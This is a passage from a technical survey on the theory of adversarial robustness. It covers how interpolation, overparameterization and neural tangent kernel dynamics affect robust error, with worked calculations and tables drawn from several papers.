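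For small attack radii and for some high-dimensional problems, Peng and Yang's own rates contradict their conclusion that optimal robustness is hopeless for any network that fits its labels this closely, whatever its architecture. For example, with d = 10, β = 4, n = 10,000 and a Euclidean attack with ε = 0.2, the attack term is 0.04, the clean term is 0.017 and the extra term is 0.001, ignoring constants. An interpolating method can then be almost as robust as any other. The theorem neither guarantees nor rules out that training finds such a method.

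They compared several methods on 80 noisy examples of f*(x) = x³ − x, with x between −2 and 2 and a noise variance of 0.5. The table gives median errors over 100 repetitions.

| Method | Clean error | Robust error, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial, no interpolation | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Same, moved to within 0.3 of each label | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomial with a singular kernel, exact fit | 0.093 | 0.827 |
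| Nearest neighbour | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Minimum-norm ReLU network, exact fit | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The first two rows differ only at the training points, so the whole difference in robust error comes from fitting noise. Even a perfect estimate would have a robust error of almost 0.06 here, because f* changes within each ball.

More data lowered the robust error of the methods that don't interpolate and raised it for those that do. On another target function, with ε = 0.1, increasing n from 80 to 300 lowered the local polynomial's robust error from 0.191 to 0.121 and raised the singular-kernel method's from 1.233 to 2.246. A denser training set puts more noisy labels within the adversary's reach.

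Peng and Yang also trained a network with three hidden layers to predict the fuel consumption of cars, using 300 examples from the Auto MPG dataset. With two input features, the clean test error rose by 14% between epoch 30 and epoch 1,000, from 0.595 to 0.681, while the robust error at ε = 0.1 rose from 1.313 to 3.042. The clean error was lowest at epoch 30 and the robust error at epoch 20. This suggests that the best stopping time in practice is earlier for robust error. It is still compatible with the result that one stopping time gives both optimal rates, because the rates ignore constant factors. With seven features the robust error rose less, as the theory predicts for higher dimensions, but the added features also carried more information about fuel consumption, which may have contributed to the smaller rise.

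### Linear and random-feature models

In linear models with more weights than examples, interpolation can reduce robustness even when the labels contain no noise. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Tifrea and colleagues, 2021) calculates the robust error of the minimum-norm interpolant for these models and finds that a ridge penalty lowers it.

A simple case shows why. Let the inputs have d independent standard Gaussian coordinates, let the labels be ⟨θ, x⟩ with ‖θ‖₂ = 1, and let n = d/2. The interpolant w recovers only the part of θ that lies in the span of the training inputs, so ‖w‖₂² and ‖w − θ‖₂² are both about 1/2. Under a Euclidean attack, the robust error is

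a² + 2ab√(2/π) + b², where a = ‖w − θ‖₂ and b = ε‖w‖₂

For ε = 0.3, the robust error is 0.784. Multiplying all weights by 0.75 raises the clean error from 0.50 to 0.53 but lowers the robust error to 0.742. Shrinking the weights by a small fraction c raises the clean error by an amount proportional to c², but reduces the adversary's effect by an amount proportional to c. Some shrinkage therefore lowers the robust error at any positive radius.

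The effect can be much larger when the labels are noisy. In *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, Hao and Zhang (2024) study benign overfitting in linear models, where the minimum-norm interpolant fits the noise but its clean error still goes to 0. They prove that this interpolant is always vulnerable to attack, even when the true function is not. According to Peng and Yang's (2026) summary of the result, the interpolant's robust error can grow without limit.

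The mechanism is similar to that of the spiky kernel. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, and each input has 100,000 extra coordinates whose tiny variances add up to 1. The extra parts of different inputs are nearly perpendicular, so the model can use them to fit the noise in each label separately. This takes weights with a squared norm of about 1,000σ². These weights add only about 0.01σ² to the clean error, because a new input's extra part is nearly perpendicular to those of the training inputs. An attack with ε = 0.1 can move the input along the weights, which adds about ε² · 1,000σ² = 10σ² to the error.

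Hao and Zhang also prove that, under suitable conditions, no ridge penalty makes both the clean and the robust error of a regularized model small. This conflict is more serious than the one in the fixed-dimensional results, where early stopping attains both rates. The two results don't contradict each other, because Hou and colleagues keep d and the norm of the target fixed while n grows, whereas Hao and Zhang study models with more parameters than examples. Hou and colleagues add that Hao and Zhang's assumptions about the true function effectively reduce the NTK to a linear model.

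Overparameterization can also raise the robust error without interpolation. In *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, Hassani and Javanmard (2022) study random-feature regression, in which a two-layer network learns only its second layer and the first has fixed random weights. They train it adversarially and let n, d and the number of features grow in proportion. Their exact formula shows that a large number of features can raise the robust error. Spikes at the training points can't be the cause, because the adversarially trained model doesn't fit the labels exactly. According to Peng and Yang (2026), the clean error in this line of work is lowest in the overparameterized range, but under stronger attacks the robust error is lowest outside that range.

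In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) prove that an adversarially trained linear classifier can overfit some noisy training labels and still have nearly optimal clean and robust error, provided the perturbations are moderate. They assume two classes, each clustered around its own centre. The table lists the assumptions that differ between these results.

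| Work | Model and dimension | Label noise | Fits the labels | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | NTK, fixed d | yes | no, stops early | optimal rate |
| Hou and colleagues | NTK, plain or spiky, fixed d | yes | yes | grows at least like log(nε^d) |
| Peng and Yang (2026) | any method, fixed d | yes | within δ | depends on δ and nε^d |
| Donhauser and colleagues | linear, high-dimensional | none needed | yes | higher than with a ridge penalty |
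| Hao and Zhang | linear, overparameterized | yes | yes | can diverge while clean error vanishes |
| Hassani and Javanmard | random features; n, d and features in proportion | yes | no | can rise with the number of features |
| Chen, Cao and Gu | linear classifier, adversarially trained | yes | yes | nearly optimal for moderate attacks |

Dimension is the most important factor in applying these results to images. If small colour images filled the unit cube evenly, an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 would contain at most a fraction 10^(−3694) of them. No training set would then contain a second image within the adversary's reach, and the logarithmic growth would be irrelevant. Real images fill only a tiny part of the cube, which violates the assumption that the density is bounded away from 0. If they lie near a surface of low dimension, that dimension might replace d, but the theorems for fixed d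 don't cover this case. The linear results don't require a training input within the adversary's reach, so their mechanism more plausibly explains why image classifiers are vulnerable.

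## How adversarial training changes a network's own kernel

The NTK results in the previous section hold for networks so wide that training leaves their kernel almost unchanged. In networks of ordinary size the kernel changes, and in experiments from 2022, adversarial training and clean training led to different kernels. The implications for clean and robust error depend on how well a classifier performs with each kernel.

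### The tangent kernel of a finite network

Every network has a tangent kernel, whatever its width. If θₜ contains all the weights after t epochs (passes through the training data), the kernel at that moment is the same inner product of weight gradients as before:

Kₜ(x, z) = ⟨∇f(x; θₜ), ∇f(z; θₜ)⟩

A small gradient step on the training loss changes the score at x in proportion to

−Σᵢ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) ℓ′(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

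where ℓ′ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the score. Adversarial training replaces every xᵢ in this sum with a perturbed input, which the attack chooses using the current weights. The inputs in the sum therefore keep moving even if the function K stays the same.

A network with one hidden layer and no activation function shows why width keeps the kernel still. For a single number x, let

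f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣwᵣx

with m hidden units, where each aᵣ is 1 or −1 and each wᵣ is a standard Gaussian draw. Its kernel is xz multiplied by (1/m) Σᵣ (aᵣ² + wᵣ²), which is about 2. Adding aᵣ/√m to every wᵣ raises the slope of f by exactly 1. If the slope was 0 before, this raises the kernel's factor by exactly 1/m. With 10,000 units, the network has learned a new function while its kernel has changed by 0.005%.

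In *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, Tsilivis and Kempe (2022) note that a wide network's kernel stays nearly constant during training only if the initialization is suitable and the learning rate is low. With the large learning rates common in practice, the kernel changes quickly in the first epochs and slowly afterwards. During the slow phase, known as lazy training, the network behaves almost like a linear model whose features are the gradients ∇f(x; θₜ).

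### Freezing the kernel partway through training

To separate the effect of the kernel from that of the classifier built on it, Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, trained networks in two stages. They first trained a ResNet-18, a residual network with 18 layers, on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 for up to 100 epochs, using either clean or adversarial training. They then froze the kernel and trained the linear model

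f(x) = ⟨θ − θₜ, ∇f(x; θₜ)⟩

for another 100 epochs. This "centred" model leaves out the original network's score f(x; θₜ), so it starts at 0 everywhere, and the first stage affects it only through the kernel. The attack was projected gradient descent within an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Frozen kernel | Clean second stage: clean accuracy | Clean second stage: robust accuracy | Adversarial second stage: clean accuracy | Adversarial second stage: robust accuracy |
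|---|---|---|---|---|
| At initialization | 34.1 | 0.0 | 10.5 | 6.3 |
| After 100 epochs of clean training | 85.1 | 41.4 | 84.9 | 76.2 |
| After 100 epochs of adversarial training | 79.7 | 55.5 | 81.2 | 57.5 |

Ordinary adversarial training of the whole network gave 81.6% clean and 51.8% robust accuracy. A linear model that used the kernel from adversarial training, but was itself trained only on clean images, did slightly better under attack than the network that produced the kernel. Stopping the first stage after 10 epochs raised robust accuracy to 62.1%. Loo and colleagues suggest this as a faster defence, since training the linear model takes only about twice as long as clean training.

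More surprisingly, a network trained on clean images had almost no robust accuracy, but a centred model trained on clean images with that network's final kernel reached 41.4%. Adversarial training of the centred model raised this to 76.2%. Loo and colleagues explain the 41.4% by noting that the centred model uses only the final kernel, whereas the network's final score adds up changes made under all the earlier kernels, including the fragile ones from the first epochs. They only speculate about the 76.2%, suggesting for example that it may help to learn the general structure of the task before its local details.

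The true robust accuracy may well be lower than this. Loo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown projected gradient descent to be an effective attack on centred models, and tests with it greatly overestimated the robustness of Yadav and colleagues' random-feature model.

Another of their experiments adds to the doubt. Starting from the network with 10 epochs of adversarial training, they again subtracted the original scores but let the kernel change during the second stage. At a low learning rate, the kernel moved by only 0.014 on a scale where 0 means no change in direction, yet robust accuracy was 45.0%, compared with 62.1% when the kernel was frozen. Either robustness is extremely sensitive to small changes in the kernel, or the attack works less well on the frozen model. Attacks that don't rely on the model's gradients could help distinguish the two explanations.

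At a radius of 8/255, the ranking of the methods with a clean second stage was similar. The centred model on the adversarial kernel had 49.2% robust accuracy, compared with 35.8% for ordinary adversarial training and 32.3% for the centred model on the clean kernel.

### Robust and non-robust features

Tsilivis and Kempe examined which parts of a kernel an attack exploits. Let K be the kernel matrix on the training inputs, Y the vector of labels and K(x, X) the row of kernel values between x and the training inputs. If K has eigenvalues λᵢ and eigenvectors vᵢ, the function that fits every label is a sum of features

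fᵢ(x) = (1/λᵢ) K(x, X) vᵢ (vᵢᵀY)

Each feature is itself a classifier. It counts as useful if its clean accuracy is better than chance, and as robust if an attack on that feature alone cannot bring its accuracy to zero. The bar for robustness is low, because a feature with 10% accuracy under attack can pass it.

In several infinitely wide networks, on MNIST and on the images of cars and planes in CIFAR-10, the features with the largest eigenvalues were mostly robust and looked similar across architectures. One seemed to reflect an image's main colour, for example, and another its horizontal edges. Many features with smaller eigenvalues were useful on clean images but failed under attack. Training fits the directions with large eigenvalues first, which is one possible explanation for why clean training can gain accuracy late while losing robustness.

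Features with small eigenvalues can be fragile. The RKHS norm of fᵢ is |vᵢᵀY|/√λᵢ, so if two features fit equally large parts of the labels and one has an eigenvalue 100 times smaller, its norm is 10 times as large. For a smooth kernel, the upper bound on its slope is then also 10 times as large. Its actual slope may be smaller, so a feature with a small eigenvalue need not be fragile.

Keeping only the most robust features gave some robustness on cars and planes, but no selection of features gave both robust and reasonably accurate predictions on ten-class MNIST. Tsilivis and Kempe conclude that adversarial training, or some other change to the data, is probably necessary. They kept or dropped whole features at their original weights, so they did not test every function that the same kernel could represent.

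The kernel also made it possible to attack networks close to the fixed-kernel regime without access to their trained weights. Perturbations were calculated from the infinite-width kernel, using only the architecture and the training data, and applied to two-layer networks with 1,000 and 10,000 hidden units. By the end of training, these perturbations reduced accuracy to zero, as did attacks that used the networks' own gradients.

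### How far the kernel moves

Both groups compared kernels by the angle between their matrices:

distance(K, K′) = 1 − tr(KᵀK′) / (‖K‖_F ‖K′‖_F)

where ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm. Multiplying a kernel by a constant doesn't change this distance.

Using 500 training images, Loo and colleagues found that the kernel came close to its final form within about 30 epochs under both clean and adversarial training, but the two final kernels differed. When they switched from clean to adversarial training at epoch 50, the kernel changed again, but much less than it had at the start. The clean kernel was therefore closer to the adversarial kernel than to the initial one.

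Tsilivis and Kempe tracked the kernel of a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with an attack radius of 8/255. Under adversarial training, the kernel turned further from its starting direction than under clean training, but it settled after a few epochs. The clean kernel kept growing, and its norm ended up orders of magnitude larger than the adversarial kernel's. The adversarial kernel's smaller norm is consistent with greater robustness, since a kernel with smaller values makes the score respond less to each training example.

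Loo and colleagues report that adversarial training leaves the kernel's eigenvalues more evenly spread, while Tsilivis and Kempe report that it concentrates them in the top 20. Both findings can be correct because the papers use different measures, as well as different networks and attack radii. Loo and colleagues' effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues' shares of their sum, whereas Tsilivis and Kempe measure the top 20's share of the sum of squares. Suppose one 500 × 500 kernel has 40 eigenvalues of 1 and 460 of 0, and another has 20 of 1 and 480 of 0.05. The second kernel is higher on both measures, with an effective rank of about 225 rather than 40 and a top-20 share of 94% rather than 50%.

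Both papers used small networks by today's standards. In a follow-up, *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) tracked a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs under clean training and three adversarial methods. With all four, the kernel changed very little between epoch 10 and epoch 100, when they first lowered the learning rate. They stress that the kernel can change again later, so conclusions from the early epochs may not hold for the final network.

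They also offer a theoretical reason why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. In their theorem, perturbing the inputs shifts the kernel by an amount small compared with ε, and they argue that a large enough ε would shift it significantly. But the theorem assumes random perturbations that are independent of the images, the weights and the loss. An adversary chooses perturbations using all three, so the theorem gives little support to the explanation.

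### Convergence with a fixed kernel

Theories that assume a fixed kernel leave out these changes, but they can describe adversarial training step by step. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) prove in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* that adversarial training of a wide enough network reaches a low training loss under the attack used in training, even if that attack does not find the worst allowed perturbation of each input.

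The main idea is easiest to see in a model that is linear in its weights, with a convex loss. At each step, the attack picks some perturbed inputs, and gradient descent updates the weights on them. Let θ* be the weights with the lowest robust training loss within distance R of the start. On whatever inputs the attack picks, the loss of θ* is at most its worst-case loss. The standard analysis of gradient descent against a changing convex loss then gives, after T steps of size α with gradients no longer than G,

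average loss under attack ≤ robust loss of θ* + R²/(2αT) + αG²/2

With the best step size, the last two terms add up to RG/√T. For R = 10 and G = 1, it takes 10,000 steps to bring their sum down to 0.1.

Near its initial weights, a wide network is almost linear in those weights, so Gao and colleagues can extend the argument to deep networks. For a network to come within η of the best robust loss, its width must be of order R⁹D¹⁶/η⁷, where D is the number of layers. With R = 1, D = 3 and η = 0.1, this is about 4 × 10¹⁴ units per layer, ignoring constant factors.

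The best robust loss near initialization also has to be low. For two-layer networks, the assumption is that the kernel's RKHS contains a function that stays close to the correct label on every ball around a training input. The distance R needed to reach such a function can grow exponentially with d.

Fitting the training set robustly takes a richer class of functions than ordinary fitting. A class that can robustly fit any labels on any n well-separated inputs in d dimensions has a VC dimension of at least order nd, while ordinary fitting is possible with order n log n. For n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, these are about 150 million and 540,000, ignoring constants. Both figures are for fitting arbitrary labels, and real images may need much less.

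### From training loss to test loss

The convergence theorem bounds training loss but not test loss. Stability is one way to extend the bound to test loss. If replacing any one training example changes the loss on every input by at most s, the expected generalization gap is at most s. This argument does not require measuring the complexity of a hypothesis class.

Consider the linear model again, trained on two datasets that differ in one example. If the loss is convex and smooth and the steps are small enough, a step on the shared examples never moves the two weight vectors apart. The example that differs moves them apart by at most 2αG/n per step, so after T steps

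clean gap ≤ 2αG²T/n

The worst-case loss is still convex, but it is generally not smooth. For a linear classifier, for instance, the term ε‖w‖₁ has a kink wherever a weight is 0. Near a kink, two almost equal weight vectors can have very different gradients, so even a step on the shared examples can separate them. Convexity limits this effect, and the same calculation gives

robust gap ≤ 2αG²(√T + T/n)

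The extra term, 2αG²√T, does not depend on n, so more examples do not reduce it, but smaller steps do if the total training time αT is fixed. Suppose G = 1, n = 50,000 and αT = 100. The clean bound is then 0.004. The robust bound is about 2 with 10,000 steps, which is useless for a loss of at most 1, but it falls to 0.024 with 100 million smaller steps. With at least n² steps, the robust bound is at most twice the clean bound.

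For a fixed kernel and training time, this argument therefore gives no reason for the required number of examples to grow faster for robust error than for clean error. Both bounds grow in proportion to αT if the number of steps stays fixed and the steps get larger, which is a reason to stop early. The calculation requires the loss to be convex in the weights, so it does not directly apply to a network whose kernel changes.

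### Vulnerability near the starting weights

A network can also stay too close to its random starting weights to be robust. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Ullah and colleagues, 2022) proves this for two-layer networks with a fixed second layer, according to Fu and Wang's *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs* (2023). Fu and Wang object that the result unrealistically requires inputs of length 1.

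A rough calculation for a very wide ReLU network makes the result plausible. The first-layer weights are standard Gaussian, the output weights are ±1/√m, and the input has length 1. At the start, the score is typically about 0.7, but its gradient with respect to the input has length √(d/2), or 39 for d = 3,072. Moving the weights by a total distance R changes the score by at most R and the gradient by at most roughly R. With R = 1, a perturbation of length about 0.045 is enough to bring the score to 0. For an image of norm 28, the corresponding length is 1.3, and an ℓ∞ attack of radius 8/255 can produce a perturbation of length up to 1.74.

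This is consistent with the two-layer result of Gao and colleagues. Their network starts with pairs of units that cancel exactly, which removes the random gradient, and they let R be as large as the data require. A lazy network is vulnerable in this calculation because R is small compared with √d.

### Long adversarial training

Fu and Wang derive a formula for a very wide network at every moment of adversarial training with squared loss. They replace the perturbation ball with a search that moves each input uphill on the loss for a fixed time S, at a speed cᵢ(t). They also keep the gradient with respect to the input at its initial value, whose squared length is gᵢ. If the clean error on example i is eᵢ = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ, the search increases it to

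eᵢ · exp(gᵢcᵢ(t)S)

Each training step then acts on these larger errors. Averaged over random starting weights, the result is

fₜ(x) = K(x, X) K⁻¹ (I − e^(−KΞ(t))) Y

where Ξ(t) is a diagonal matrix whose i-th entry is the integral of exp(gᵢcᵢS) from time 0 to t. Clean training has the same formula with t in every diagonal entry. In this model, adversarial training therefore amounts to running a faster clock for each example. If all the clocks run three times as fast, a pattern with eigenvalue 0.01 is 95% fitted at t = 100, compared with 63% under clean training.

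As training continues, the exponential term vanishes and fₜ converges to K(x, X)K⁻¹Y, the same interpolant that clean training reaches. Fu and Wang call this convergence "degeneration" and believe it is the main cause of robust overfitting. Early stopping would help because it ends training before the adversary's effect disappears.

Their model probably exaggerates the effect. The adversary's search multiplies the clean error, so the attack has no effect once the network fits a label exactly. An adversary with a fixed radius can still find a point within that radius where the score is wrong. The adversarially trained VGG-19 described earlier overfitted badly but still withstood many attacks on test images, while the normally trained one withstood none.

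The adversary also has little influence in this model. In an infinitely wide fully connected network, gᵢ depends only on the length of xᵢ, because the random weights favour no direction. If all inputs have the same length and all searches run at the same speed, the clocks all show the same time. Adversarial training then passes through the same functions as clean training but reaches them sooner, so any robustness comes from when training stops.

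This result is compatible with the convergence theorem of Gao and colleagues, although Hou and colleagues contrast the two. The theorem concerns the lowest training loss reached at any step, while degeneration concerns the function after unlimited training and its robustness on new inputs.

### Choosing a robust function with the same kernel

Fu and Wang's practical method, Adv-NTK, learns the diagonal entries of Ξ. It builds the kernel predictor on one part of the training set and chooses the entries to minimize the robust squared loss on the rest. For CIFAR-10, they used 10,000 images for the predictor and 2,000 for choosing the entries. The finite networks and the plain NTK interpolant used all 12,000. The table gives robust test accuracy in per cent under an ℓ∞ attack of radius 8/255.

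| Architecture | Finite network, adversarial training | NTK interpolant | Adv-NTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 layers | 26.9 | 2.8 | 23.5 |
| Fully connected, 5 layers | 21.1 | 4.7 | 21.9 |
| Fully connected, 10 layers | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.2 |
| Convolutional, 3 layers | 12.6 | 1.3 | 26.8 |
| Convolutional, 5 layers | 11.1 | 1.7 | 23.5 |
| Convolutional, 10 layers | 10.0 | 3.5 | 13.1 |

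Random guessing gives 10% on ten classes, so adversarial training of the finite networks had failed in several rows. Adv-NTK's lead in those rows is little evidence of an advantage over a well-trained network. In the top row, where adversarial training worked best, it beat Adv-NTK by more than 3 points.

The comparison with the NTK interpolant is more informative. Both columns use the same kernel, yet robust accuracy for the three-layer convolutional network rises from 1.3% to 26.8%. This difference comes almost entirely from which function the method chooses.

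It is less clear how much of the gain comes from learning a separate entry for each training label. Setting all the entries to the same value t gives the ordinary NTK predictor stopped at time t, which Hou and colleagues showed can attain the optimal robust rate. Fu and Wang compare their method only with the fully trained interpolant. A clean-trained predictor stopped at a well-chosen time might achieve much of the same improvement.

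### What a difference between kernels shows

The experiments show that clean and adversarial training select different features, but not that clean and robust error need different kernels. An adversarially trained network has a single tangent kernel at the end of training, and its clean and robust errors are both measured on the same function.

Loo and colleagues' best reported clean accuracy (85.1%) and robust accuracy (76.2%) both came from the kernel of clean training, with different second stages. If anything, these results favour using one kernel for both clean and robust accuracy. But if the attack was too weak, the robust figures don't establish which kernel is better.

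The distance between two kernels is also a poor predictor of the errors they lead to. The spiky kernel from the previous section adds h = n^(−1/5) to the diagonal of the NTK matrix. If n = 2,150 and all of that matrix's entries are close to 1, the distance between the two kernels is about 0.00001. Yet when both fit all the noisy labels, the clean error of one can go to 0 as n grows while the other's does not.

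The complexity bounds also don't directly apply to a trained kernel, because they require a class chosen before seeing the labels. Suppose a network h has memorized the labels of 10,000 training examples, including the noisy ones, with scores of +1 and −1. The function K(x, z) = h(x)h(z) is a valid kernel, and h has norm 1 in its RKHS. The clean formula W/√n gives a complexity of 0.01 however badly h does on new inputs, because it does not account for the search that produced h.

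A learner can avoid this problem by training the kernel on one half of the data and the final classifier on the other half. The kernel is fixed before the second half is used, so the clean and robust bounds both apply to the classifier, whether the kernel came from clean or adversarial training.
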